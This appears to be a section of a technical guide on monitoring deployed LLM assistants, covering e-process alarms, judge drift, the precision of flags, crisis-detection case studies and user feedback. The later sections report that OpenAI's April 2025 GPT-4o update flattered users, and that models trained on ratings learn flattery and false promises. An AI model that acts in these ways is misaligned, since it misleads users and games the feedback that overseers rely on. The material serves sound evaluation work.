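An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks it. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still at most 4%. If that claim is true, the odds are fair and no strategy can be expected to make money. If the gambler gets rich, the claim is probably false.

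After each conversation, the gambler's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + *λ*(*x* − *m*)]

Here *x* is 1 if the judge fails the conversation and 0 if the conversation passes, *m* is the highest failure rate the claim allows (0.04), and *λ* is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose *λ* before seeing the verdict and keep it small enough that wealth can't become negative.

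A *λ* of about 0.52 is the best bet size for detecting a rise to 6%. Each failure then multiplies wealth by 1.5, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.98. If 4% of conversations fail, the average multiplier is exactly 1. In a day of 500 conversations, 20 failures cut wealth to about a seventh, while 30 failures multiply it by about 10.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, sets the alarm threshold:

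probability that wealth ever reaches 1/*α*, if nothing has changed ≤ *α*

For a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, *α* is 0.05 and the threshold is 20. This is because a gambler who started with 1 unit, stopped on reaching 20, and got there more than 5% of the time would have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Two days with 30 failures each would take wealth from 1 unit to more than 20.

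The simple version is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 30 normal days, a gambler making fixed bets has lost almost everything and would need another 26 days at a 6% failure rate just to get back to 1 unit. One remedy is to base the size of each bet on past results, so that the gambler bets little while there is no sign of a change.

Another option is to start a new bet at every step and combine the bets. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) uses such methods, called e-detectors, which include some forms of CUSUM. An alarm threshold of *b* guarantees an average of at least *b* observations before a false alarm. The company gives up the 5% lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm to detect late changes more quickly.

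### Alarms for harmful changes

An alarm on the judge's verdicts shows only that the verdicts have changed. The company needs some human labels to learn whether the assistant is failing more often.

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed an alarm of this kind in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do little damage and allow continuous checking without more false alarms. Their method compares a deployed model's error rate with its error rate on earlier, trusted data. It can work when only some predictions have labels, or when labels arrive late in batches.

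*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that requires fewer labels because it adds a second model's labels and corrects them as in prediction-powered inference. The monitor calculates a cautious upper estimate of the original error rate and a cautious lower estimate of the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when the lower estimate exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen.

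The researchers tested the monitor on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from standard benchmarks. Each step supplied one human-labelled question and 15 without human labels. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only the human labels raised its alarm about 30 steps later, at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

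In a similar test on images, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor with no human labels raised no alarm during the test.

Because this method uses the average since launch, it is slow to detect a change in a product with a long good record. Suppose the support assistant fails 1% of the time for 100 days and then 3% of the time, and the company tolerates a rise of one percentage point. The average doesn't pass 2% until 100 days after the change. To detect it sooner, the company would have to restart the average regularly or use a method that gives more weight to recent data.

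### Telling judge drift from a worse assistant

If the apparent failure rate rises, the assistant may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. A provider can update the model behind a judge without notice, and staff can change its prompt. Li tested a way to separate the two explanations, which has three parts:

1. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every item.
2. A strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of items. A set of e-processes combines both judges' scores and tests whether the strong judge's average has fallen by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for any criterion in any topic.
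3. The strong judge also regrades an anchor set of 200 fixed examples with fixed human scores, one randomly chosen anchor for every five items of traffic. Another set of e-processes tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores has changed in either direction.

The answers in the anchors never change, so a change in the assistant can't affect them. If the gap moves, the judge must have changed. Li chose alarm thresholds that give each set of e-processes at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

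A stricter judge can set off the main alarm before the anchors reveal the cause. The attribution rule therefore allows a waiting period, measured in items of traffic:

| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | Before the main alarm, or within the waiting period after it | The judge changed |
| Yes | Not by the end of the waiting period | The assistant got worse |

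Li took 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, two public datasets with human ratings. From each dataset he drew streams of 1,200 items and introduced a change after item 300, with 60 runs for each condition. To imitate a worse assistant, he filled one topic with answers that the strong judge rated low and the cheap judge rated high. He also made real changes to the strong judge, either replacing it with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash or giving it a stricter prompt.

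| What changed | Correct verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Answers got worse in one topic | Assistant | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge model | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt, with or without worse answers | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

*The last row uses a waiting period of 300 items.*

The 60 out of 60 result for the new judge model came from an easy test of the attribution rule. The main alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge was unlikely to set it off and make the assistant look worse. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered most scores and did set off the main alarm. In a separate comparison of detectors, Li counts 97% of the new-judge runs as detections, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

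In half of the runs in the last row, the assistant's answers had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict for these runs because a changed judge can't be trusted to measure the assistant. A company that gets this verdict has to recalibrate the judge and then check the assistant.

A longer waiting period made the attribution more accurate. With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, the rule wrongly identified the assistant as the cause in 29 of 120 runs with a 50-item wait, and in 10 with a 300-item wait. The longer wait delayed the result but did not reduce the number of real drops the rule detected.

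Anchors must also appear often enough to provide evidence quickly. Li repeated the test with only 50 anchors, one for every 20 items, and artificially lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25. The rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the assistant on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors, one for every five items, it made this error 0 times on HelpSteer2 and 5 times on TL;DR. Using too few anchors can lead a company to withdraw a good release.

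Li also compared the anchor e-process with the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, and used 60 streams without a change to set the Page-Hinkley threshold. The test's false alarm rate was 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR. The e-process detected the lenient judge in 97% and 83% of runs, respectively, and didn't need change-free streams to set its threshold.

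The full system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that, the strong judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. A version that cost 21% as much missed most drops in quality. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels.

The streams were semi-synthetic, because Li, the only author, assembled them from stored answers and inserted a single abrupt change. Li used two datasets and took all the judges from one model family. In the tests of a worse assistant, Li also treated the original strong judge as correct, so the results show how well the system detects a fall in that judge's scores, not in quality as people see it.

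Anchors can also miss problems. Li's anchors cover all topics together, so they could miss a judge that has changed only on questions about code, for example. They become outdated if the company changes its policy on what is acceptable. They also can't detect the problem that Kleinkop and colleagues studied, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the traffic has changed. Detecting that requires new labels on recent conversations.

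The support company would need more anchors than Li used, because its verdicts are yes or no and its failures are rare. A one-percentage-point fall in the judge's specificity is enough to make the failure rate seem to double, but it would produce only two extra flags among 200 acceptable anchors. It would produce 20 among 2,000, but labelling that many anchors would take about 100 hours at three minutes each. The anchor set also needs known failures to test whether the judge still catches them.

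### Alarms by segment

Averaging over all traffic can hide a rise in one topic's failure rate, just as it can hide drift. If refund questions make up 5% of conversations and their apparent failure rate jumps from 4% to 14%, the overall rate rises only to 4.5%, far below the 6.6% limit.

Li found the same effect in experiments where answers became mildly worse in one topic. An e-process that pooled all topics never detected the change, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. Separate e-processes for each topic detected it in about half of the runs at 20% and about 72% at 30%, but almost never at 10%, so splitting the data by topic doesn't help if too few items are scored.

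The support company would run into this problem with refunds. A random sample of 500 conversations contains only about 25 refund questions. The alarm limit, three standard errors above 4%, would be about 16%, so four failures in a day would trigger an alarm, and that would happen by chance about once every 60 days. If the company graded 250 refund conversations a day instead, the limit would be 7.7%, and the chart would detect the jump to 14% on the first day almost every time. To calculate the overall failure rate, the company would have to weight these conversations down to their 5% share of all conversations.

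Each additional chart adds false alarms. If one chart has a false alarm about once in 740 days, forty independent charts produce one about every 18.5 days. The company can keep the whole set to one false alarm in 740 days by raising each chart's limit from three standard errors to about four. With 500 conversations per chart, the limit becomes 7.5%, and a chart would detect a rise to 6% on only about 8% of days, compared with 28% with the lower limit.

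Operators often try to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the charts that raise an alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that no limit below 100% can hold at every moment if a system's average time between false alarms is finite. Such a system will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. Someone who waits for that alarm and then checks which charts raised it will find only false discoveries, even if the wait averages 10,000 observations.

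One proposal is to set a limit on the false discovery rate that grows in proportion to how long monitoring is expected to last. For example, an operator who wants a rate of at most 10% over an expected 1,000 steps would set the limit to 0.0001 per step. One of the proposed procedures also requires less evidence from each chart when several charts show a change. With forty charts, if four show a change, each needs only a quarter of the evidence that a single chart would need. That suits LLM products, because one bad release may affect several topics at once.

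If the company only wants to know whether something has changed, it can combine weak evidence from all the charts, which may trigger an alarm sooner. Finding out which topics are affected can take more data.

### When the first weeks may already be bad

All these alarms need a baseline. If the support assistant was already failing too often at launch, a control chart based on its first weeks would include that failure rate in its normal range and raise no alarm.

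*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing against a fixed acceptable level instead of past performance. It uses the same betting rule as above, but *m* is the highest error rate the operator will accept. The method assumes that the correct answer becomes known after every prediction, which doesn't happen with a support assistant. The company could instead have people review 50 random conversations a day and bet against the claim that at most 2% fail. If the true failure rate were 4%, the wealth would typically reach 20 in about eight days, even if the rate had been 4% since launch.

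Basing the alarm on the judge's verdicts would be risky. If the judge's specificity were one percentage point lower than the company believed, an assistant that fails only 1% of the time could eventually set off the alarm.

For a chart based on the judge, the company should therefore have reviewers label a random sample of conversations from the first weeks before it uses those weeks as a baseline. If reviewers find five failures in 500 conversations, the true failure rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. That range is acceptable if the company can tolerate a 3% failure rate, but it extends past a limit of 2%.

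The baseline also needs enough data. If the company estimates the usual apparent rate from ten days of 500 conversations each, the standard error is 0.28 points. If the estimate is too low by that amount, false alarms increase from one in 740 days to about one in 200.

Customers and products change, so a baseline that was right in January may be wrong by June. One option is to update it automatically, for example by comparing today with the previous four weeks, but a rolling baseline can miss a slow decline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations of LLM agents that learned from one another. A chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms about ordinary learning. A rolling baseline avoided most of these alarms and caught an agent that turned bad over 10 steps, but it largely missed one that turned bad over 800.

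They also prove that, with a rolling baseline, the chance of an alarm after a lasting shift returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once the reference window contains only data from after the change. CUSUM has the same problem if its baseline rolls. If the support assistant began giving an outdated refund deadline and nobody responded to the first alarms, a chart with a four-week rolling baseline would treat the wrong answers as normal a month later.

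The company could keep a fixed baseline and replace it, even after an alarm, only when staff know why the rate has moved and fresh labels show that the new level is acceptable. If the company resets the chart to the new rate without these checks, it may make a lasting fault part of the baseline. Xie lists recalibration, human review, an audit, a fallback system and suspending a feature as possible responses to an alarm, and notes that a detected change may also invalidate the old calibration.

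## Flagging single conversations: evidence from a production system

An alarm can show the support company that more conversations are failing, but not which customers got a wrong answer. To find those customers, staff have to read the conversations the judge flags, and most of its flags are false.

### Why rare failures make most flags false

As calculated earlier, only 900 of the judge's 3,870 daily flags are real failures, a precision of 23%. The reason is easiest to see as a ratio:

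real flags / false flags = (failures / acceptable conversations) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For the support assistant, this ratio is (1 / 99) × (0.90 / 0.03), or about 0.3 real flags for every false one. The judge is 30 times as likely to flag a failure as an acceptable conversation, but acceptable conversations are 99 times as common. For half the flags to be real, the judge would have to flag only 0.9% of acceptable conversations instead of 3%. If the company improved the assistant until only 0.1% of conversations failed, the same judge's precision would fall to about 3%.

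*HALLMARK* (2026) applies this calculation to LLMs that check reference lists for fake citations. If 2% of the entries are fake, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash detects fewer fakes, but 9.3% of its flags are correct because it raises far fewer false ones.

### Setting the cut-off

Reading all 3,870 flags at three minutes each would take about 194 hours a day. Suppose staff have only 40 hours a day, enough to read 800 conversations. If they read 800 of the flags at random, they will find about 186 failures. The cautious judge described earlier, with 30% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, raises only 399 flags, but 300 of them are real failures, so staff would find more failures in half the time. They would find more with the existing judge only if they could read more than about 1,300 of its flags a day.

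If the metric gives each conversation a probability of failure instead of a yes-or-no verdict, staff can start with the highest and stop when their time runs out. The company can also work out how far down the list it is worth reading. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for data that software extracts from financial documents. Put in terms of failures, a review is worth its cost when:

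probability of failure > *r* + (cost of a review / cost of an uncaught failure)

Here *r* is the probability that an error remains after the review. Suppose a review costs $2 and reviewers make no mistakes, so *r* is zero. The cut-off then depends on what a failure costs (these costs are invented):

| Failure | Cost if nobody catches it | Review if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Curt tone | $4 | 50% |
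| Wrong refund deadline | $40 | 5% |
| Mishandled mention of suicide | $20,000 | 0.01% |

If 23% of flags are real, it is worth reading flags about refund deadlines but not flags about tone. The safety classifier in the earlier example raised about 1,045 flags a day, 45 of them on conversations with signs of suicidal thinking. If the assistant mishandles one in 20 of those conversations, each flag has about a 0.2% chance of pointing to a mishandled crisis, which is small but still about 20 times the cut-off.

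*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zefr, a content-moderation company, decides which of an LLM's moderation decisions to send to a person. Zefr estimated the cost of an undetected error from the customers it would lose, and put the cost of a review at about 64% of that. By the rule above, a review would be worth its cost only if the LLM's decision were at least 64% likely to be wrong. The paper's own formula adds a cost for missed errors and also subtracts one for caught errors, which counts the benefit of a review twice and halves the break-even point to 32%. Either threshold would be far too high for flagging conversations that involve a crisis.

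A review is also worth more if staff can still act on the failure. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking outputs by their likely impact, the scope for intervention and the cost of review, as well as by the chance that they are wrong. Staff can correct a wrong refund deadline the next morning, but a customer in crisis may need help within minutes.

### How false flags overwhelmed MagicSchool

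MagicSchool's graders run after a conversation, while a separate system alerts teachers in real time to worrying messages from pupils. The graders' flags are meant to help analysts find faults in the product that engineers can then fix.

Over six months, the graders ran 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second LLM re-examine every reported failure, and it corroborated about 8,400 of them (6%). The second LLM may have been wrong in some cases, and it could not find failures the graders had missed because it saw only the ones they reported.

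In one incident, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the model behind the judge. The AI products had not changed, but staff spent time investigating before they could confirm the cause. Regrading an anchor set could have pointed to the judge much sooner.

MagicSchool made three changes to its graders:

- **Unanimous panels.** A grader runs the same judge up to five times and raises a flag only if every run fails the reply. It stops at the first pass, so most replies need only one or two runs. Split verdicts go into a separate, lower-priority record.
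- **A judge model for each kind of failure.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many questions of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for structure and mathematics. One low-cost grader uses Claude Haiku 4.5.
- **Narrower rubrics.** Depending on the grader, staff told the judge to pass anything debatable, to fail a reply only if the fault dominated it, or to assess the reply as a whole instead of failing it on any one item in a checklist.

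The rubric for excessive praise shows how a checklist can cause false flags. The old version failed any reply with three or more phrases of praise close together, so it flagged warm replies that also gave useful corrections. The new version fails a reply only if it has at least five such phrases, the praise is obvious on a careful first reading, and the praise takes the place of teaching.

For six graders, all for tone or educational value, MagicSchool applied the rule that a fault must dominate the reply. It did not apply the rule to any grader in the critical category. The support company should likewise not apply it to critical faults, because one wrong refund deadline can make an otherwise excellent reply a failure.

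### What the changes achieved

The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases, made up of difficult requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The improvement is large, but the two precision figures are not strictly comparable because staff reviewed all 88 later flags by hand and used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 earlier ones. The number of real failures rose even though the test cases stayed the same, so either the old graders missed some failures or the first review wrongly dismissed some.

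Much of the new precision also comes from two simple graders. All 16 flags for malformed replies and all 14 for cut-off replies were real, which accounts for 30 of the 43 failures. Among the other 58 flags, only 13 were real, a precision of 22%. Both of these graders use a single run, so panels had nothing to do with their results. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of 20 further flags for incomplete replies, but its total of 43 is possible only if most of them were false.)

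The 49% may not hold for live traffic either. MagicSchool adjusted the graders using the same 2,482 cases, so the graders may do worse on new ones. The cases were also designed to make failures likely.

The team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, 12 to 79 for each grader, to check that the graders would still catch them. In one, a pupil mentions in the middle of an essay that they want to hurt themselves, and the reply comments only on the essay. Individual graders caught between 73.3% and 100% of their cases before the changes, and all 21 graders caught every case afterwards.

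A grader that catches every case in a small set may still miss others. The lower 95% confidence bound on the capture rate is 95.4% for the grader with 79 cases and 73.5% for the one with 12. The perfect score also partly reflects how the team built and used the set. The team rejected any version of a critical grader that missed a case. For most kinds of failure, it also dropped cases on which people and LLM judges disagreed, which removed some of the cases a judge would be likely to miss.

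Nobody knows how many real failures the graders miss in live traffic. The severe cases were deliberately obvious. The narrower rubrics and unanimous panels also make the graders more lenient. MagicSchool used to include random production conversations in its tests, but it stopped because real failures were too rare to affect the results.

The method did not work for every kind of failure. Five more graders checked whether replies had followed all their instructions, and even the best versions flagged only between 2% and 21% of the test cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now think writing a separate grader for each of the most important instructions would be better.

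### Why repeated runs help less than expected

The support company could run its judge three times on each conversation and flag the conversation only if all three runs flagged it. If the errors were independent, the chance of flagging an acceptable conversation would fall from 3% to 0.03³, or about 0.003%. Sensitivity would also fall, from 90% to 0.9³, or about 73%, because a failure would go unflagged if any run missed it.

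A judge's repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* using LLMBar, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. The correlation between errors in repeated runs was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models.

They modelled the correlation by letting the chance of an error vary from item to item according to a beta distribution, and the model's predictions closely matched the panels' actual accuracy. The same model gives the chance that all three runs flag a conversation:

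*p*(*ps* + 1)(*ps* + 2) / [(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)], where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1

Here *p* is the chance that one run flags it and *ρ* is the correlation between runs. Setting *p* to 3% gives the rate of false flags, and setting it to 90% gives the sensitivity. These are the results for the support assistant:

| Panel | False flags per day | Real failures flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2,970 | 900 | 23% |
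| Three independent runs | 3 | 729 | 99.6% |
| Three runs, correlation 0.7 | 1,745 | 858 | 33% |
| Three runs, correlation 0.95 | 2,756 | 893 | 24% |

With a correlation of 0.7, the panel removes only about 41% of the false flags, but it also misses far fewer failures than an independent panel would. MagicSchool saw a similar effect when it required three unanimous runs instead of one for three of its critical graders. Without any change to the rubric, flags on the test cases fell by about 40% on average. The team's records suggest that rubric changes accounted for most of the overall improvement.

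In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, so a panel would have little inconsistency to filter out.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, used a Llama 3.3 70B judge that gave identical verdicts in three runs but flagged 55 of the 65 replies that contained a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, for lacking one. More runs would not have removed these false flags. When the researchers asked the same model only whether each reply contained a recognised resource, it answered correctly for 54 of the 55.

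Safety classifiers can have the same problem if one of their categories is too broad for the product. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the annotated material as unsafe, compared with 2% for OpenAI's moderation model and 1% for Google's. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers much of what therapists normally say. Few verdicts changed across five runs of each model.

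Different models on a panel also make some of the same mistakes, as described earlier. In one of Kohli's datasets, the majority vote of nine models was right on 77.7% of items, while the best single model was right on 84.2%. A company may therefore gain more by finding the best judge for each type of failure than by adding weaker judges to a panel.

### Crisis flags at Ash and ChatGPT

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. An LLM judge checked each of 20,000 real conversations four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed.

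Of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the psychologists reviewed the 276 that the judge flagged in at least one of four runs, and confirmed a risk in 45 (16%). Reviewing that many was more work than they could sustain, so the researchers required at least three flags in four runs for 10,000 conversations from December. The psychologists then reviewed 68 conversations and confirmed a risk in 35 (51%). The judge and its prompt were the same in both months.

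The September reviews gave some evidence that the stricter rule was safe. In three conversations about self-harm, neither the chatbot nor the classifier had offered crisis resources, and the judge had flagged each conversation in at least three runs. The 318 conversations with only one or two flags contained no such failure.

Unlike MagicSchool, Slingshot also had clinicians review a random sample, which included conversations that the judge had passed. They read 600 conversations without knowing which ones the judge had flagged, and found six with signs of risk. The judge had flagged 11, including all six, so its precision was 55% and its sensitivity 100%. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The sample came only from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

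Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, sent ChatGPT 450 test prompts and triggered only two alerts to parents, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. These figures don't give the alert system's sensitivity, which would require knowing how many of the prompts deserved an alert. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), some of the test accounts were not linked to a parent, and unlinked accounts do not send alerts.

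### What it means to find no failures

The chatbot offered crisis resources in all six risky conversations in Ash's random sample. The clinicians therefore found no failures to do so in the 600 conversations they read, but the failure rate may still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the one for which:

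(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

For Ash, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, so the result is compatible with up to 100 failures in 20,000 conversations. It is even weaker evidence about how the chatbot handles people at risk, since only six of the 600 conversations involved such a person. A chatbot that failed 39% of them would still have a 5% chance of handling all six correctly.

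The support company could use the same rule to put an upper limit on the number of failures its judge misses. Suppose staff spend 50 hours reading 1,000 random conversations that the judge passed and find no failures. Up to 0.3% of passed conversations, or about 290 a day, could still be failures, so the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 76%. In the example, the judge actually misses 100 failures a day, and staff would find none in a sample of 1,000 about 35% of the time.

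Random samples are almost useless for measuring the rarest harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If reviewers read 1,000 random messages and found no bad response to a user with such signs, the upper limit on the rate of these bad responses would be 0.3%, which is 30 times the share of messages that show the signs at all. For this reason, OpenAI also relies on the difficult test conversations described earlier.

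Looking for the relevant conversations first takes far less work than sampling at random. Suppose the support company wants evidence that its assistant mishandles no more than 1% of conversations with signs of suicidal thinking. By the rule of three, staff need to read 300 such conversations without finding a failure. These make up 0.05% of traffic, so staff would have to read a random sample of about 600,000 conversations, which would take 30,000 hours. Using the safety classifier, they could find 300 by reading about 7,000 flagged conversations, in roughly 350 hours.

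The 1% limit would then apply only to the kinds of conversation that the classifier detects. One Ash user wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help, but the safety classifier missed the self-harm content when the user relied on the code alone. An assistant that could not interpret the code would have failed that user, and the classifier would not have flagged the failure.

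## Incident reports: user feedback and what deployed metrics missed

A safety classifier detects only the harms it was trained to recognise, but users may react to a fault that nobody anticipated. The support company can collect these reactions at almost no cost. However, only some customers react, often late, and their reactions depend on what they believe.

| Signal | Who responds | What delays it | Why a satisfied user may be misinformed |
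|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The few who choose to rate | Users often wait for the final answer | A wrong answer can be friendly and welcome |
| Rephrased question | Users who notice a problem and keep trying | It takes at least one more message | Someone who believes a wrong answer won't ask again |
| Abandoned session | Everyone who leaves, for any reason | The company has to wait to be sure they have gone | People leave after right and wrong answers alike |
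| Complaint | Users with a serious problem and time to report it | The user must first discover the mistake | Those who never discover it never complain |
| A/B test | Two randomly chosen groups of users | The length of the test, often a week | The test compares one of the signals above |

Users rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a coding assistant whose users rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. The mood of users' follow-up messages gave evidence about 67% of conversations. The rest had no follow-up because the user sent only one message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages often contain negative feedback and rarely contain praise, so a user who gives no feedback isn't necessarily unhappy.

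Users may also report the worst failures through channels other than the thumbs buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. They then asked 13 eBay users to report an imagined fault through a prototype. Some of those with a serious or technical problem skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a reporting link or customer support. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs rating applied to the latest output or the whole feature.

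### Satisfied but misinformed

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people like answers that mislead them through sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. In one of its three experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves about 62% more in the right than those who read a reply that agreed with the community. They also rated the reply's quality 9% higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, and were more willing to use the model again.

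Real ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to find Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations of all three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, which suggests that people mark an answer down only once they notice the harm. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

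### What an A/B test can detect

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version, so a change in the customer base can't explain a difference between the groups. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a typical design. Each version gets 10% of traffic for a week, and the company compares how many people use the chatbot and how much.

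Such a test would give the support company 70,000 conversations per version, or 1,400 ratings per version if customers rated 2% of them. If the thumbs-up share is usually 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between versions is about three percentage points. A doubling of the true failure rate from 1% to 2% would lower the thumbs-up share by at most about one point, unless unhappy customers rate more often than others. The test would detect a one-point drop only about one time in ten.

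### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI catch the sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the users in the test liked the sycophantic responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran offline tests, safety tests, hands-on trials by expert staff and an A/B test on "a small number" of users. The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

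The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B results were positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the user signals and launch.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and that night changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

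The sycophancy may have started earlier. In March, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had. The version OpenAI restored was from late March, and CEO Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If so, an A/B test against that version would have compared two flattering models.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and plan an opt-in trial phase for some updates.

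### When a metric becomes a training reward

OpenAI had also trained the April update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the added reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

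The same thing could happen to the support assistant. Suppose that 40% of customers who rate a correct refusal of a refund give it a thumbs-up, but 90% of those who rate a mistaken promise to pay do. If training on ratings turns correct refusals into false promises in 2% of all conversations, the thumbs-up share rises by one percentage point while the true failure rate triples, from 1% to 3%. The ratings miss these failures because customers rate the conversation days before they find out that no money has arrived.

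OpenAI had trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so those ratings could no longer serve as an independent check in its A/B test. Switching to another metric helps only if the same fault doesn't also raise that metric. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the flattering version were also more likely to come back each day.

Some developers use such signals as rewards on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a reply, partly because these reactions correlate with retention and engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* advises against using user signals as direct rewards. Its team found that models trained to predict thumbs-up or continued chatting were easy to exploit:

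- Users often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "thank you" are common, so it rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so it can score the topic instead of the answer.

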